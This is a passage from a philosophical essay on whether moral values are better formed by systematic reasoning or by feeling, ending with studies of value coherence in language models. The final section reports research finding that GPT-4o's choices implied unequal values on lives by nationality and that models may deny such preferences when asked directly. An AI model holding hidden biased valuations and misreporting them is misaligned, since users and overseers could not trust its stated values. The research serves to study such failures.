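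These three judgements can't all be true if "better than" is transitive. If A is better than B, and B is better than A+, then A is better than A+, which contradicts the first judgement. Someone could hold all three judgements for years and give the same answers every time without noticing a problem, as long as she compared the populations in pairs. Considering all three populations together might make her uneasy, but she needs an explicit inference to see that no ranking fits her judgements. This is good support for part of the third premise. It isn't obvious that retraining her sympathies or imagining an impartial spectator would have revealed the conflict.

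She can repair it in several ways, each with a drawback. She could accept that B is better than A, which follows if only total welfare counts. But she can repeat the step from A to B, doubling the population and cutting everyone's welfare by a quarter each time. After ten rounds there are about a million people at a welfare of 4.5, and by the same reasoning this is better than A. Parfit called the end of this sequence, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, the Repugnant Conclusion.

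She could instead decide that A+ is worse than A because its average is lower. But if only the average matters, then in a world where everyone lives in agony at −100, creating more people at −90 would be an improvement. If she denies that B is better than A+, she has to prefer a world where half the people have 20 to one where everybody has 60. A few philosophers, including Larry Temkin, have argued that "better than" may not be transitive, since different considerations may matter in different comparisons. Someone who accepts this can keep all three judgements, but will have the circular preferences that money pumps exploit.

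A gap in her ranking would also help, but only if she weakens her third judgement from "A is better than B" to "B isn't better than A". If any two populations must be either equal or one better than the other, her judgements still conflict. A+ must then be at least as good as A, and since B is better than A+, B must be better than A. But if she can't rank A against either of the others, as the student couldn't rank the two schools, all three judgements can stand. Parfit's later work on imprecise comparisons takes this approach.

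Reasoning doesn't determine which of these repairs she should choose. The formal model gives every starting judgement equal weight when measuring faithfulness, and Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic version would have to allow for people being more committed to some judgements than to others. If she is surest that A is better than B, that may be because the thought of losing such good lives moves her most. Her choice would then rest partly on the strength of a feeling, although she would better understand what she was giving up.

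We sometimes have reason to distrust one of the feelings. Michael Huemer defends the Repugnant Conclusion partly by arguing that people can't grasp very large numbers, so their dislike of a huge population of barely worthwhile lives is weak evidence against it. Evidence of scope insensitivity gives his argument some support. The argument is a weaker reason to give up the judgement about A and B, because populations of one thousand and two thousand aren't especially hard to imagine.

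### Coherent prejudice

Critics of reflective equilibrium object that a person who starts with prejudices will probably end with them. Richard Brandt, whom Brun and colleagues quote, wrote that the method seems to be "no more than a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". In *Moral Hermeneutics, Coherence Epistemology, and the Role of Emotion*, Ellis (2015) similarly argues that consistent moral intuitions may still be unfounded, and no more credible than an equally consistent set of opposite ones.

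The formal model can make a prejudice worse. In another of Beisbart and colleagues' examples, someone starts with only three commitments. With the same content as before, she would favour her sister when needs are equal, in the case of the filling, and in the case of the emergency surgery. The process leads her to the principle of helping those closest to her first. She then also rejects feeding the starving stranger before paying her brother's fine, a case on which she previously had no opinion. If her judgements instead favoured members of her own race, the same steps would turn three prejudiced judgements into a general principle and apply it to a new group of victims.

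Defenders reply that this criticism applies to *narrow* reflective equilibrium, in which a person only tidies up the views she already has. Rawls and Norman Daniels recommended a *wide* version, in which she must also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and whatever else she has reason to believe about people and the world. Suppose a man in 1900 thinks that only people who can follow politics should vote, and that women can't follow it, so women shouldn't vote. His views are coherent, but if he learns that women follow politics as well as men do, his own principle requires him to let them vote.

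Changes in factual belief have had this effect on real principles. Brun and colleagues summarise a paper in which Manuel Cordes discusses the British rule against trying a person twice for the same crime. Once DNA testing could produce strong new evidence after an acquittal, the rule conflicted with what people thought was right in particular cases, and lawmakers relaxed it without anyone having to find a flaw in its logic.

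The man could protect his prejudice by choosing facts to suit it. Daniels therefore requires the background beliefs to have support other than the moral judgements they are meant to justify. If the man believes that women can't follow politics only because he is sure they shouldn't vote, that belief doesn't support his judgement. Ellis proposes a related test. A view is less credible if it keeps needing new assumptions to fit the evidence, because almost any view can be made to fit if its defender may invent enough of them. The man might say that every woman who understands politics is an exception, or has a husband who coaches her, but each such claim makes his view less credible.

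These tests work only for people willing to apply them. Ellis describes interviews from 2004 with 49 people who believed that Saddam Hussein was involved in the attacks of 11 September 2001. The interviewers showed them contrary evidence, including President Bush's statement that there was no connection, and only one person gave up the belief.

Disagreement may help in some cases. According to Brun and colleagues, Folke Tersman argues that someone shouldn't treat her judgement as a considered judgement, or use it as a starting point, if people as well placed to judge as she is dispute it. But a bigot may not accept that his critics are well placed to judge, and he may live among people who all agree with him.

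The wide version does not solve the problem in every case. Someone whose contempt for a group depends on a false belief can correct that belief, but someone who doesn't care about foreigners may reach a wide equilibrium without starting to care, even if he accepts everything an anthropologist could tell him about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a person who will not give up an appalling conviction to a scientist who will not give up creationism. Both can follow every procedure of their field and still reach unreasonable conclusions. This is a fair defence of the method, since no method can rule out such cases, but it concedes the critics' main point.

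### Verdicts in search of reasons

Systematic reasoning is of little use if people rarely do it, and Haidt doubts that they often do. In the social intuitionist model from his 2001 paper, a person hears about an act and immediately feels that it is right or wrong. If someone asks why, she looks for reasons to defend that feeling, much as a lawyer does for a client. Her reasons persuade a friend mainly by making him see the act in a way that gives him a new feeling. People also influence one another just by sharing their verdicts.

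Haidt allows for two other routes, though he thinks both are rare. A person can sometimes reason her way to a verdict that goes against her first feeling, especially if that feeling is weak and she has time to think. She can also look at a case from someone else's side and find that she now feels differently. In his model, then, reasoning can repair conflicts, but mostly when people reason with each other. Someone who won't look for objections to her own view may still hear them from a friend who disagrees.

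Haidt's most famous evidence is *moral dumbfounding*, in which someone sticks to a moral verdict while admitting she can't give a reason for it. With Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy, he interviewed 30 students in a study they circulated in 2000 but never published in a journal. In one story, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, sleep together once on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Only 20 per cent of the students said this was all right, and only 13 per cent said the same about another story, in which a woman cooks and eats a piece of a corpse from the laboratory where she works.

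The interviewer then argued against each reason the students gave. When they mentioned the risk of a disabled child, he reminded them that the two had used contraception, and when they mentioned damage to the relationship, he pointed out that the two had become closer. Students often dropped one reason after another, but few changed their verdict, and some said they just knew it was wrong.

Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman challenged this reading in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015). They found that people tended not to believe the story's assurances. A reader who thinks sex between siblings is very likely to cause lasting harm has a reason to condemn it, even if an experimenter tells her that this time it didn't. She might also think the siblings took a serious risk and were lucky. Railton makes a similar point with two people who play Russian roulette and walk away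 unhurt. Others thought incest was wrong in itself, which is also a reason, although the interviewers hadn't treated it as one. After Royzman and colleagues excluded everyone with either kind of reason and went back over inconsistent answers, only one participant out of 53 was still dumbfounded.

This objection to the original interviews is strong, but it may go too far. Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied in 2020 that ticking a reason on a list doesn't prove that the reason led to the verdict. They asked whether people mentioned the possibility of harm before anyone suggested it, endorsed it afterwards, and applied it consistently to other risky activities. Few people did all three, and some of the rest admitted that they had no reason. Someone who condemns Julie and Mark because something might go wrong, but doesn't object to contact sports, may well have found that reason after reaching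 her verdict.

Dumbfounding is also poor evidence that anyone's values are incoherent. A student who condemns every case of incest but can't explain why is treating like cases alike, though she lacks a more general principle to support her verdict. If she also sincerely believed that harmless acts between consenting adults are never wrong, she would have a contradiction to resolve, and the interviewer's questions could have helped her find it.

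### Disgust and quick inference

If feeling comes first and reasons later, changing how people feel should change what they condemn. Thalia Wheatley and Haidt tested this in 2005 by hypnotising people to feel a flash of disgust whenever they read a particular word. Some then read about Dan, a student who tries to choose discussion topics that will appeal to both professors and students. When the description contained the word, a few participants thought Dan was up to something. But the average rating of how wrong he was rose only from about 3 to 14 on a scale from 0 to 100, so most people still thought he had done little wrong.

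In other experiments, researchers induced disgust with foul smells, dirty desks and bitter drinks. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 such studies, published and unpublished, in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (2015). On average, disgust made people's judgements harsher by 0.11 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person from the disgusted group would judge more harshly than one from the other group about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if disgust had no effect. When Landy and Goodwin adjusted for the likelihood that unsuccessful studies had gone unpublished, the effect disappeared (−0.01).

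They had found the largest effects with tastes and smells, so stronger disgust might still have worked. But in 2020, 11 laboratories repeated the best-known bitter-drink experiment with more than 1,100 people and found no such effect.

These studies concern *incidental* disgust, which comes from something unrelated to the act people are judging. They don't test whether disgust at incest itself leads people to condemn incest. Their failure is mildly reassuring for people who form values by feeling, because it suggests that an unpleasant smell in the room, which is clearly irrelevant, hardly changes what they think is wrong.

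Joshua May draws on this research in *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018), where he argues that moral judgement depends mainly on reasoning, and that feelings play a smaller part than Haidt believes. Suppose someone is outraged to hear that a nurse has given a patient a fatal dose. When she learns that the pharmacy had mislabelled the bottle, she stops blaming the nurse, although the death is just as upsetting. Her verdict depended on what the nurse knew and intended, and May thinks people infer such things, even when they do it too quickly to notice.

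May also sets a dilemma for anyone who wants to dismiss a large class of moral judgements as the product of bias. Clearly irrelevant influences, such as smells, have small effects, while those with large effects, such as whether someone caused harm on purpose, usually seem relevant. This fits the evidence on disgust well but the decoy experiments less well. The 14 per cent of ratings that crossed the midpoint within about a week also suggest that some judgements are fairly unsteady whatever their source.

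May's case supports the third premise much less than the title of his book might suggest. He uses "reasoning" to mean forming a belief on the basis of other beliefs, consciously or not. Most of what he describes is automatic processing, and the woman who forgives the nurse hasn't compared any principles. If May is right, moral judgements are more responsive to reasons than Haidt believes, but people are less likely to need systematic reasoning to keep their judgements coherent.

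### Philosophers as a test

Professional philosophers should be a favourable test of systematic reasoning, because they compare cases and principles for a living. In a 2012 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave pairs of moral cases, including trolley cases, to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. The order of the cases affected judgements in all three groups, and it affected the philosophers about as much as the others.

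The order of the cases also affected which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards. One was the doctrine of the double effect, which says that causing a death as a side effect can be permissible when causing it as a means would be wrong. Some of the philosophers had evidently adjusted a principle to fit their recent judgements, as reflective equilibrium recommends. But those judgements depended on the order of the cases, so their reasoning passed this irrelevant influence on to the principle.

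In a further study in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman added a problem in which the same policies are described either as saving some people or as letting others die. They asked some participants to consider different versions of the case and different ways of describing it before answering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effects of order and wording. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about such cases were no less affected.

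A defender of the method could answer that people who know about order effects can guard against them by going through the cases in both orders and trusting only the judgements that stay the same. This is sensible, but familiarity with the effects didn't protect the philosophers in the study. The experiments also lasted only minutes, while a philosopher may think about a case for years and discuss it with colleagues who met it in a different order. The results therefore suggest that expertise doesn't make philosophers' initial judgements steadier, though they don't rule out that long reflection removes the influence of order.

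Reasoning can still change what people value. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students in large philosophy classes to read and discuss an article on the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Afterwards, 43 per cent of the students who had discussed meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the others. Among the 495 students whose campus restaurant receipts the researchers had, the share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group.

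The students could also watch a video, so feeling might explain much of the effect. In a follow-up study with 730 students, everyone read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism, and half also saw footage of factory farms. The share who thought eating factory-farmed meat was unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, with no difference between those who saw the footage and those who didn't. The 50-minute discussions took place in small groups, so some students may have been persuaded by the argument while others went along with their classmates.

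## When a principle and a feeling disagree

The students who came to believe that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong still had to decide whether to act on that belief when they chose lunch. A person's principles may favour one choice while her feelings favour another. If feelings are as unsteady as their critics claim, she should follow the principle. But the principle may be bad, and then her feelings may be all that stops her from acting on it.

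### The philanthropist who stops caring

Immanuel Kant gives the classic case for principle in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A man helps others out of sympathy. Then his own troubles overwhelm him, and he stops feeling anything for other people. He still has the means to help, and he tears himself out of what Kant calls a "deadly insensibility" and helps because it is his duty. Kant claims that this is the first time the man's action has genuine moral worth.

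One can accept that duty is more reliable than sympathy without accepting Kant's claim about worth. The people who need the philanthropist's help need it just as much while he is grieving. If he gave only when he felt moved, whether they ate would depend on his private life. The claim about worth is more doubtful. O'Leary explains that, on Aristotle's view, Kant's philanthropist does the right thing but falls short of virtue, because his feelings conflict with his action. A patient in hospital might agree with Aristotle if she learned that her friend had visited only out of duty.

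Principles don't always get people to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* describes Michael Bratman's example of Sam, who is depressed and deep into a bottle of wine. Sam has to get up early and says it would be best to stop, but he goes on drinking. A low mood can therefore keep someone from following principles he still holds. Kant's example also depends on the philanthropist's principle being a good one.

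### Huckleberry Finn, Himmler and Edwards

In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, Bennett (1974) considers people whose principles were bad. One example is Huck, the narrator of Mark Twain's novel, a white boy from the slave state of Missouri. He is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping slavery. As they near the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience troubles him because he believes he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did Huck any harm. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in, but feels sick when Jim calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has. When two slave hunters ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, Huck can't bring himself to tell the truth and says he is white.

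Bennett points out that Huck has arguments for giving Jim up and none against it. Huck fails to do what he thinks is right, and afterwards believes he has been weak and wicked.

Bennett contrasts Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps. In a speech to SS generals, Himmler praised his men for carrying out mass killings and remaining "decent fellows". Bennett takes this to mean that Himmler felt sympathy for his victims and overrode it on principle, and he attributes Himmler's stomach trouble to this conflict.

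Bennett's third example is Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American theologian who seems to have felt no such conflict. Edwards argued that a punishment should be exactly as bad as the crime. Because God is infinitely excellent, he reasoned, any crime against him is infinitely bad and deserves eternal torment. He added that the saints in heaven will watch the damned suffer without pity, because they will know that pity isn't fitting. Bennett considers this morality worse than Himmler's.

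Edwards is the most useful of the three for judging systematic reasoning because he reasoned carefully and expected feelings to conform to his conclusion. Huck never examined the principles he picked up from the people around him, so his story doesn't show that feeling is a better guide than careful thought. Edwards's views about God, punishment and pity support one another well. Someone who accepted his premises but was horrified by the conclusion would be less coherent than Edwards, but most people today would think her morally better.

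In *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, Holton argues that Bennett misread Himmler. In the same speech, Himmler said that his men owed decency only to people of their own blood, and that worrying about the victims would be a crime against that blood. He had also complained of stomach pains in 1928, long before the murders. If Holton is right, Himmler had no sympathy for his victims that his principles needed to override, and he was more like Edwards, whose feelings and principles agreed.

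Clarke (2020) argues in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* that Huck's principles also shape his sympathies, which is a more serious problem for Bennett. Jim plans to buy his children out of slavery, or have someone steal them if their owner won't sell. Huck feels sorry for the owner, a man he has never met, and shows no sympathy for the children. Near the end of the novel, he helps Tom Sawyer turn Jim's rescue into a cruel game. They fill the cabin where Jim is held with rats and snakes, and hide a piece of a brass candlestick in his food, which damages his teeth. Huck is delighted with how well this works. Holton thinks Twain abandons any careful portrait of Huck in these later chapters. But Huck's reaction to the plan for Jim's children comes in the same chapter as his lie to the slave hunters, so Clarke's point doesn't depend on the ending.

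Bennett thinks sympathy should sometimes give way to principle. A mother whose sick child screams at the doctor should hand the child over despite her sympathy. For Bennett, as for Adam Smith, principles can stand in for a person's best feelings when those feelings fail, much as duty does for Kant's philanthropist. A person's feelings can also show her that a principle needs to change. The poet Wilfred Owen entered the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier, and what he saw made him a virtual pacifist. But Huck never thinks of revising his principles, and he gives up morality because he concludes that it is too much trouble.

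These cases show that a coherent set of principles can be worse than an unsystematic feeling. They don't show that feeling is usually the better guide, because Bennett chose them knowing that slavery, genocide and eternal torture are wrong. Someone could as easily collect cases where the principle was better, such as that of a man who believes in equal treatment but is disgusted when he sees two men kiss. Bennett also admits that nobody can look at the morality they currently accept and declare it bad, so a person in Huck's position can't choose between principle and feeling by asking which is mistaken.

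### Acting against one's better judgement

Philosophers call acting against one's own considered judgement *akrasia*, or weakness of will. Donald Davidson thought it was possible but always irrational, because it violates what he called the principle of continence, the requirement of reason that people do what they judge best in the light of all the reasons available to them. By this standard, Huck acted irrationally even though he did the right thing.

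Alison McIntyre (1990) and Nomy Arpaly (2000) argue that a considered judgement, like any other belief, can be badly formed if a person leaves out reasons she has. Arpaly gives the example of Emily, who has always thought she should do a doctorate in chemistry. As the work goes on, she becomes restless and sad because it doesn't suit her talents or interests, but she never sees this as a reason to leave. One day she quits on impulse, calls herself lazy and feels relieved. Her feelings responded to good reasons that her deliberation had missed. McIntyre thinks that persistent reluctance can be a sign that someone has overlooked something.

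In her book *Unprincipled Virtue*, quoted in the blog post *Rational Akrasia* (2009), Arpaly writes that following a bad judgement can make someone "significantly irrational", while acting against it would make her "only trivially so". She therefore accepts that what Emily thinks conflicts with what she does, but denies that staying in chemistry would be the best way to resolve the conflict.

Arpaly explains Huck's behaviour in the same way. During their journey, Huck keeps noticing things that show Jim is a person like himself, and he responds to them without ever drawing that conclusion. Clarke replies that the episode could be explained equally well if Huck sensed only that Jim deserved somewhat better treatment than other slaves. Later, Huck decides that Jim is "white inside", which lets him admire Jim without changing his mind about anyone else.

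Holton doubts that Huck's motive was ever just a feeling. Twain described the episode as a collision between "a sound heart" and "a deformed conscience". He also remembered seeing a man kill a slave by throwing a lump of iron ore at him. Twain, who was ten at the time, believed the man had a right to do it, yet thought it "somehow wrong" and couldn't have said why. He seems to have held two conflicting moral judgements, only one of which he could defend.

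Joshi (2017) proposes a compromise on which people who act against their considered judgement are always irrational, but in cases like Huck's the fault lies in their beliefs, not their actions. On this view, Huck still ought to resolve his conflict by changing his mind about slavery.

This is hard to apply, because a student who really is lazy may feel just as Emily does. Neither can tell from Arpaly's argument whether she is lazy, but McIntyre's point gives both a reason to reconsider.

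### Hare's two levels

Since neither principle nor feeling is always right, several writers have tried to say when to rely on each. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare distinguishes two levels of moral thought. At the *intuitive* level, people follow simple principles, such as keeping promises, that upbringing has made second nature, and they feel guilty if they break them. At the *critical* level, they give equal weight to the preferences of everyone affected to work out which principles they should have and what to do when two of them conflict.

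An archangel with unlimited knowledge and no selfishness could think critically about every choice. People lack time and information, and are tempted to bias the calculation in their own favour. Someone who asks whether a particular lie would do more good than harm will too often conclude that it would. Hare therefore thinks people should do most of their critical thinking when they are calm and follow their intuitions the rest of the time. In *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition*, Freiman similarly argues that even if utilitarian reasoning is the best way to find the right moral standard, intuition may be the best way for individuals to meet it.

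Bernard Williams objected that people can't hold the two views of their own values at the same time. When a loyal woman hears that her friend is in trouble, she sees him as mattering for his own sake. At the critical level, she has to value her loyalty as a habit that tends to produce good results. If she keeps this in mind while helping him, she is no longer loyal in the same way, and if she puts it out of her mind, it is hard to see how critical thinking still guides her.

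A defender of Hare could reply that a doctor may know that her warmth helps patients recover and still feel warmly towards them. The reply works as long as the habit serves its purpose. It works less well if the doctor is sure that a lie would do more good on a particular occasion. Hare would tell her to distrust that certainty, but if she were right, her only reason for honesty would be to protect a habit that was doing harm.

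### Automatic and manual modes

Greene (2013), in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, compares moral gut reactions to a camera's automatic settings, which are quick but inflexible, and explicit moral reasoning to its manual mode, which is flexible but slow. He argues that people need both.

Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, explains how Greene (2014) decides between a principle and a feeling. Greene argues that automatic reactions work well only if trial and error has shaped them, whether through evolution (the fear of snakes), culture (the fear of guns) or personal experience (a child touching a hot stove). He concludes that people should rely more on reasoning when they face "unfamiliar" problems, where they have too little of all three kinds of experience, such as climate change and global poverty.

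Greene also infers from brain scans that people should give more weight to consequences when a problem is unfamiliar. He and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they judged dilemmas. Judgements based on rights and duties went with more activity in areas associated with emotion, while judgements based on the best overall consequences went with more activity in areas associated with reasoning. This inference is the weakest part of his view. Dale and Gawronski, in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, note that many cognitive scientists have rejected his theory of moral judgement on empirical grounds. *No Need to Get Emotional?*, which treats emotions as mental short cuts, adds that people can reach either type of judgement by short cuts or by reflection. Edwards reasoned elaborately about what sinners deserve, for example, and someone may want to save the greater number out of pity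 alone.

Greene could give up this conclusion and keep his advice about unfamiliar problems, but Dale argues that the idea of unfamiliarity is too vague to use. Greene says driving is unfamiliar to a learner, but most learners have spent years as passengers and already know how to judge distances and watch for pedestrians. Almost every problem is partly familiar and partly new. Greene counts global poverty as unfamiliar, yet he describes poverty itself as an age-old problem.

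Greene (2017) responds to Railton, who thinks that moral intuitions can become well attuned to people's circumstances. Both think that progress in moral philosophy depends on better understanding the mechanisms behind our intuitions. If they are right, whether a person has had a chance to learn from similar problems may matter more than how new the problem is.

### When intuition has earned trust

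*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) proposes a test of this kind. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, while Klein studied people with remarkable intuitive skill, such as fire commanders who sense that a building is about to collapse. They agreed that skilled intuition requires an environment with reliable signs of what is going on or what will happen next, and enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those signs. Experienced nurses who care for newborns meet both conditions, and some can detect a dangerous infection before blood tests do. Stock pickers don't, because the price already reflects any useful public information.

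Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which of his patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease, and each new case made him more confident.

Confidence is therefore a poor guide. Kahneman and Klein explain that it often depends on how well a person's information fits together, not on its quality. Maya was most confident that Tom had lied about his train once all her judgements agreed.

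Kahneman and Klein are writing about professional judgement, so judging how often moral life meets their conditions takes some guesswork. A father who teases his daughter can see at once whether he has hurt her, and he gets thousands of chances to learn, so his sense of when to stop is probably reliable. A judge seldom finds out what would have happened under a different sentence, and Kahneman and Klein cite a list of professions in which experienced people perform poorly that includes court judges. People's moral intuitions are therefore likely to be most reliable about how their actions affect those they see every day.

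These are all predictions about how things will turn out. Feedback on whether an act is *wrong* is harder to identify. People learn mostly from how others react, and a whole society can react badly. Twain recalled, in a passage Holton quotes, that as a schoolboy he saw nothing wrong with slavery. The newspapers didn't criticise it, the preachers said God approved of it, and if the slaves objected, "they were wise and said nothing." A child there was in much the same position as the typhoid doctor, since everything he heard confirmed his mistake. Huck, unusually, had long conversations with Jim on the raft. This may be why he felt so much more for Jim than for Jim's children, whom he knew only as someone else's property.

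Where people can't learn a skill, a rule may do better than their judgement even if it only imitates that judgement. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then worked out a formula that imitated each clinician's decisions. On new cases the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated, because it gave the same weight to the same signs every time.

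This supports Bennett's idea that principles can preserve a person's best feelings. A donor who wrote down how she gives when thinking clearly, and then followed that rule, might remove much of the noise from her giving. But a rule based on someone's judgements also keeps any lasting bias in them. A rule based on how Huck's neighbours treated runaways would have required returning every one of them to slavery.

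### A charity budget and a man at the station

Suppose a woman gives away $1,200 a year. Each January she divides it between a charity that hands out mosquito nets abroad and a food bank in her town. One evening in March, a man outside the station asks her for $20 for a hostel bed.

Under all three proposals, she should not divide the budget by feeling alone. Hare would want her to think critically because she is under no time pressure. Greene would want her to reason about the global part of the problem because it is unfamiliar. Kahneman and Klein would point out that she has never seen what her donations achieve, so her fondness for one charity is no evidence that it does more good. Because of scope insensitivity, her sympathy also may not reflect how many people each charity helps. She could compare published results and then try an exercise Klein devised for project teams. She would imagine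 that a year has passed and her plan has failed badly, then spend two minutes writing down why.

The proposals differ more about the man at the station. Hare would tell her to act on the habits she has decided are worth having. If she concluded in January that people who walk past someone in need tend to become callous, and set aside $100 for such occasions, she should give the man $20 without working out how many nets it would buy. If she doubts the policy, she can review it next January.

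Greene's advice is less clear. According to Freiman, Greene recommends trusting intuition in everyday, local situations, which suggests that she should give. But the man's need for shelter, though age-old, now arises within a modern city's system of hostels and benefits. If she treats his request as part of the problem of urban homelessness, she should reason about it, and she may conclude that the $20 would do more good spent on nets. Her decision could therefore depend on how she describes the situation, which is why Dale's complaint about unfamiliarity matters in practice.

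Under Kahneman and Klein's conditions, she can trust some of her impressions but not others. She has been reading faces all her life, so she is probably right that the man is cold and frightened. But she has given money to strangers before without finding out what happened next, so she has little reason to trust her hunch that $20 will get him a bed tonight. Someone who has worked at the hostel for ten years might have the same hunch with good reason. The woman could ring the hostel and ask, or pay for the bed there. This advice depends on what a person has had the chance to learn, not on whether the problem is local or how much time she has. She still can't use it to decide whether a bed for this man matters more than nets for several families, since no result she could observe would settle that.

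Suppose he asks again in December, when she is exhausted and feels nothing for him. Her lack of sympathy is no evidence that he needs the bed any less. If there is money left in the $100 fund, her rule will lead her to help him anyway, as duty led Kant's philanthropist to help others. But if the fund is empty and she finds him collapsed in the snow, she shouldn't let the rule stop her from paying for a taxi to the hospital. If the thought of leaving him there horrifies her, she has good reason to change the rule in January.

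## Artificial systems: values with and without explicit reasoning

Someone deciding whether to give $20 to a man at a station can't switch off her reasoning to see what she would do without it. Researchers can do something like this with a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Many recent models can answer a question either immediately or after writing out some reasoning, so researchers can ask the same model the same questions both ways.

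A model that answers without first producing explicit reasoning steps is a measurable counterpart of unreasoned judgement, though this is not evidence that it feels anything. When researchers write that a model "prefers" an outcome, they may mean only that it picks that outcome more often than the alternative.

Turning reasoning off also changes only how a model applies whatever dispositions it has, not how training formed them. The texts it learned from include moral philosophy and court judgments, so even an immediate answer may draw on a great deal of other people's reasoning.

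### Rankings without reasoning

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of events drawn from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers then gave each event x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), chosen so that the probability of picking x over y came as close as possible to

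P(x,y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

Here Φ converts the difference between two averages into a probability, which is one-half when the averages are equal and close to 1 when x's average is much higher. This is a random utility model that also assumes the utilities are independent and normally distributed.

The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest, preferences formed a circle in fewer than 1 per cent of sets of three events, compared with 25 per cent for random choices. A model with a fixed ranking, equally likely to depart from it on any pair, could stay below 1 per cent only if it departed in no more than about one choice in a hundred. If this is right, unreasoned answers can be very coherent, which counts against the premise that judgements made one case at a time will conflict.

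A model's values can also be coherent and bad. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones. Mazeika and colleagues write that the model may deny such a preference when asked directly. They also found that a logarithmic curve often fit well with how models valued different numbers of lives or other goods. On such a curve, going from 1,000 lives saved to 2,000 adds only as much value as going from one to two, so value flattens even faster than the square root did for the donor with two letters about the flood.

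Mazeika and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and pooled the answers. Suppose a model always picks the parrot when it comes first, but only one time in ten when it comes second. The model then picks the parrot in 55 per cent of the pooled answers, which looks like a weak preference for parrots, although its choices depended mostly on the order. Pooling is a sensible way to estimate what a model favours on average, but it can't show whether the model's answers depend on irrelevant features.

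### What averaging hides

Wasson and colleagues treated the two orders separately. They asked five models, all with reasoning turned off, which of two wrongs was worse. The wrongs violated seven moral principles, including fairness, loyalty and care for people's physical well-being, which make 21 pairs of principles. The researchers took descriptions of wrongs from a study by Clifford and colleagues and used that study's ratings of how serious each wrong was to arrange them into six sets of pairs. Using both orders gave 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 altogether.

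Before a model produces a word or number, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The researchers read off the probabilities of "1" and "2". The same question always gives the same probabilities, so they didn't need to repeat any question. This removes the random variation that makes circles in human answers hard to interpret, so a circle here is a lasting conflict among the model's answers to those exact questions.

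In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking fit every pair, meaning that the model gave the higher-ranked wrong at least half of the probability. A set filled in at random would pass this test about once in 400 tries, because only 5,040 of the roughly 2.1 million possible combinations of choices on the 21 pairs match a ranking. But only 8 sets passed when the threshold was raised to nine-tenths, and only 13 satisfied the random utility model, which all 28 people in the human study of moral choice had satisfied. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because a human study has to allow for chance, while the models' probabilities were known exactly and counted as a violation if they exceeded a limit by even a tiny amount.

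In 26 of 30 cases, reversing the order of the two wrongs changed the model's ranking or, where there was no ranking, changed which choices conflicted. In one set, the model Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs with the original order and as the second least bad with the order reversed.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models satisfied both the weak utility model and the random utility model. Before averaging, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash had not satisfied the random utility model in any of its 12 sets. Averaging probably helped because the order shifts a model's answer one way in half the sets and the other way in the rest, so much of the effect cancels out. What remains may be a real tendency, but a user who asks only once gets an answer that is still affected by the order.

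This makes a low rate of circles in pooled answers weak evidence about any single answer, but it doesn't show that the rankings in *Utility Engineering* are artefacts, because the questions and models were different.

### Seven-step ladders

Wasson and colleagues could not test whether reasoning helps, because their method reads the answer before any reasoning occurs. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, compared models with and without reasoning. They took statements from the list that Mazeika and colleagues had used and had a model rewrite each one at seven levels of desirability, forming a ladder. A ladder about receiving a generator, for instance, might run from a very poor generator to an excellent one. After people and another model checked the ladders, Ajayi and colleagues kept 100.

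They then had each model compare every step of each ladder with 30 fixed statements on other subjects, 20 times per pair, ten in each order. If a model sometimes chooses a poor generator over a policy change, it should choose a better generator over the same policy change at least as often. For each ladder and fixed statement, the percentages of times the model chose each of the seven steps form a curve, which passes if it never falls. Each model produced 3,000 curves.

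In the three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, reasoning raised the share of passing curves by 17 to 33 percentage points. A flat curve also passes, so the table adds the share of curves with a statistically significant upward trend. Ajayi and colleagues report these two percentages, and the last column shows what they imply about the share of curves that both passed and had such a trend.

| Model | Reasoning | Never falls | Significant upward trend | Both |
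|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Off | 25.3% | 86.1% | 11.4–25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | On | 58.2% | 76.8% | 35.0–58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Off | 54.1% | 82.3% | 36.4–54.1% |
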